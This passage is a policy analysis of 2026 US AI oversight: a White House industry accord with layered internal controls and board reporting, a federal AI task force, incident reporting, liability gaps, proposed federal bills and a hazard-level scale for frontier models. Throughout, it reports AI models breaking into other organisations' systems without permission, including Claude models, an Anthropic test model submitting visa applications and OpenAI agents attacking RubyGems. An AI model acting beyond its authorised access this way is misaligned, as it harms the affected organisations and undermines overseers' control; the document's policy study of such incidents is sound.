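1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
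2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer addresses a failure in the news that day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly could overrule the executives. But none of the four layers includes a report to the government, so the public would still depend on the company to disclose an incident.

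The third layer is also weaker than a government test. An auditor may confirm that a company monitors its models for biological risks without measuring how much help a model gives. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which leaves them to decide what counts as a good control.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord could still have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. But a promise as general as "internal controls" would be hard to enforce this way.

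The text allows for its measures to become law eventually. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who had lobbied against the May draft of Executive Order 14409, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

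The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can coordinate agencies that answer to the president, but it cannot itself fine developers or order them to hand over models. Its influence over companies depends on what those agencies can do. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

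The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use applications" (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability".

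This brings biology back into a White House process on frontier models after Executive Order 14409 left it out. But a report on biological risk is not a test, and nobody has yet been assigned to set a biological threshold.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided some of the work. Clayton chairs the task force and runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Michael is building a system that would fill the accord's largest gap by letting developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

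The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". To comply reliably, a company would need to know what counts as an incident and how many hours it has to report one. The EU's Code of Practice sets such deadlines. According to the White House, participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

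### CISA's absence

The announcement did not mention CISA, although it is the agency that advises critical infrastructure operators. NIST and NNSA are not represented among the task force's four leaders either. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports concerns about whether the task force has the knowledge and outside relationships it needs.

The omission matters most for reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. If Michael's system is separate, the government might not connect a developer's report that its model had escaped with a power company's report of a break-in.

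The White House does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Cairncross's role brings in some cyber expertise, and Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including NSA. CISA also kept its other AI work, such as the October guidance on incidents involving agents, which it issued with NIST and NSA. CISA can therefore contribute without leading the task force, but somebody has to make sure it receives the reports.

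Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, views the approach more favourably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others.

### Lawsuits and incident reports

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say American law may not cover agents that act on their own.

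One difficulty is intent, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If a model breaks into a company's systems during a test and nobody told it to, the developer can argue that no person intended the break-in. The victim could instead sue for negligence, but would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The accord is probably too general to help a court decide what reasonable care was.

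Lawsuits also depend on victims finding out what happened, and the threat of being sued gives companies a reason to keep quiet. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that the talks concerned AI-powered attacks on banking, energy and emergency services, and covered standards for AI developers.

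The 2015 law protecting companies that share information about attacks was still in force in mid-November but was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The task force can recommend a replacement, but only Congress can renew the law.

Emergent, a company that sells AI tools for building software, gives a different account in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. It says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Reuters is the stronger source, and the two proposals would have quite different effects. A power company that reports an attack is usually the victim, but an AI developer may have caused the attack. Protecting the developer from liability could therefore leave the victim without compensation and weaken the administration's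 own preferred remedy.

A narrower protection could reduce this conflict. Congress could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, but leave the developer liable for the break-in if they can prove it with other evidence. Developers would have less to lose by reporting quickly, but would still have a reason to prevent the next incident.

### Proposals for a federal law

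The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the Energy Department test advanced models. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure as Biden's general reporting threshold. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, including a model's weights. A company that deployed a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

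The Department of Energy would develop its own tests, some of them classified, and use the results to propose standards and permanent federal oversight to Congress. The bill therefore starts with compulsory testing and leaves most of the standards for later. The department is a natural choice for nuclear risks because it oversees NNSA and the national laboratories, but it would need help from NSA or CAISSI on cyber capability.

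Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The table compares the accord with the Energy Department bill and Anthropic's draft.

| | Who tests or evaluates | Whether the government can block a release | State laws |
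|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and an independent outside auditor or evaluator | No | Unaffected |
| Energy Department bill | The Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not comply with the testing programme | Unaffected |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would not need a licence | Only by showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

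Neither bill lets the government reject a model simply because it does badly in a test. Under the Energy Department bill, a developer must take part in testing but does not need a passing score to deploy its model. If the tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Congress might have to act again before the department could stop the model's release.

Anthropic's draft provides a way to stop a dangerous model, but the word "imminent" could make it hard to use. A test can show that a model gives serious help with a weapon without showing that anyone is about to build one. Government lawyers might have a strong case that an attack is likely within a few years and still fail to show that it is imminent. However, a court hearing would let the company challenge the evidence, which Anthropic had no chance to do in June.

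The draft also leaves a gap in how it treats evaluators. If they need no licence, a company could choose one with little experience of chemical or biological weapons. Licensing would let the government check evaluators' skills and independence, but it could limit testing to a few large firms when there are already too few specialists.

Some state laws already bind developers. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including serious help with CBRN weapons and certain cyberattacks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A federal law that overrode these duties without replacing them would leave the public with less information. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

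Congress is also considering bills on DNA screening. Those bills and the Energy Department bill will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A hazard scale for frontier AI

The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, uses hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories.

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the consequences of an accident could reach. An accident at a category 3 facility would have significant effects only close to the source. At a category 2 facility, those effects could extend across the site, and at a category 1 facility, they could extend beyond it. The department classifies a facility by what could happen if its safety controls failed, so an operator's promise to take precautions does not lower the category.

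Biosafety levels are numbered in the opposite direction, from 1 for work with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill to 4 for work with the most dangerous pathogens. Each level has its own requirements for equipment, working practices and the building. The level depends on the work as well as the organism, since growing large amounts of a virus may be riskier than diagnosing a patient who has it.

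A similar scale for AI could link test results to specific precautions. If testers switched off a model's safeguards and found that it could break into a defended company network by itself, the model could receive a high hazard level. That level could require the developer to test it only on machines without internet access, guard its weights more closely and get outside approval before release. A model that could solve only simple hacking puzzles would need fewer precautions. The scale could also apply during training and testing, when many of the 2026 incidents occurred.

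The comparison is weaker on measurement. A nuclear operator can calculate how much radioactive material it holds, whereas a model's score depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow. Users can also improve a model's abilities after release by adding software or training it further. A hazard level would therefore need standard test conditions, a margin for error and rules for retesting. Separate levels for cyber, chemical and biological risks would be more useful than a single level, because a model that is excellent at hacking may be poor at chemistry.

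### Voluntary cooperation or a statute

When the accord was announced, the vice president said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation can start immediately and change as quickly as the models do. Companies may also be more open with officials who cannot punish them. Britain's AI Security Institute has gained access to unreleased models through this kind of cooperation.

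But this works only while companies want to cooperate, and they have the least reason to cooperate when they have something embarrassing to report. Mascellino reports that by the time of the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Supporters of self-policing can cite these disclosures as evidence that companies do come forward, but disclosure isn't reliable even when the law requires it. OpenAI failed to submit a report that European law required on its agents' attack on RubyGems.

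A statute would apply even to companies that refuse to sign an accord and would survive a change of president more easily than an executive order. It could also give developers the protections of a formal licensing system, such as a right of appeal.

The main objection to legislation is that Congress could write a poor test into law while the science is still changing. This is a good reason to keep benchmarks and passing scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because Congress could require testing and incident reports and let an agency update the methods. An incident-reporting law would be the easiest place to start, since an unauthorised break-in is much easier to recognise than a dangerous level of capability.
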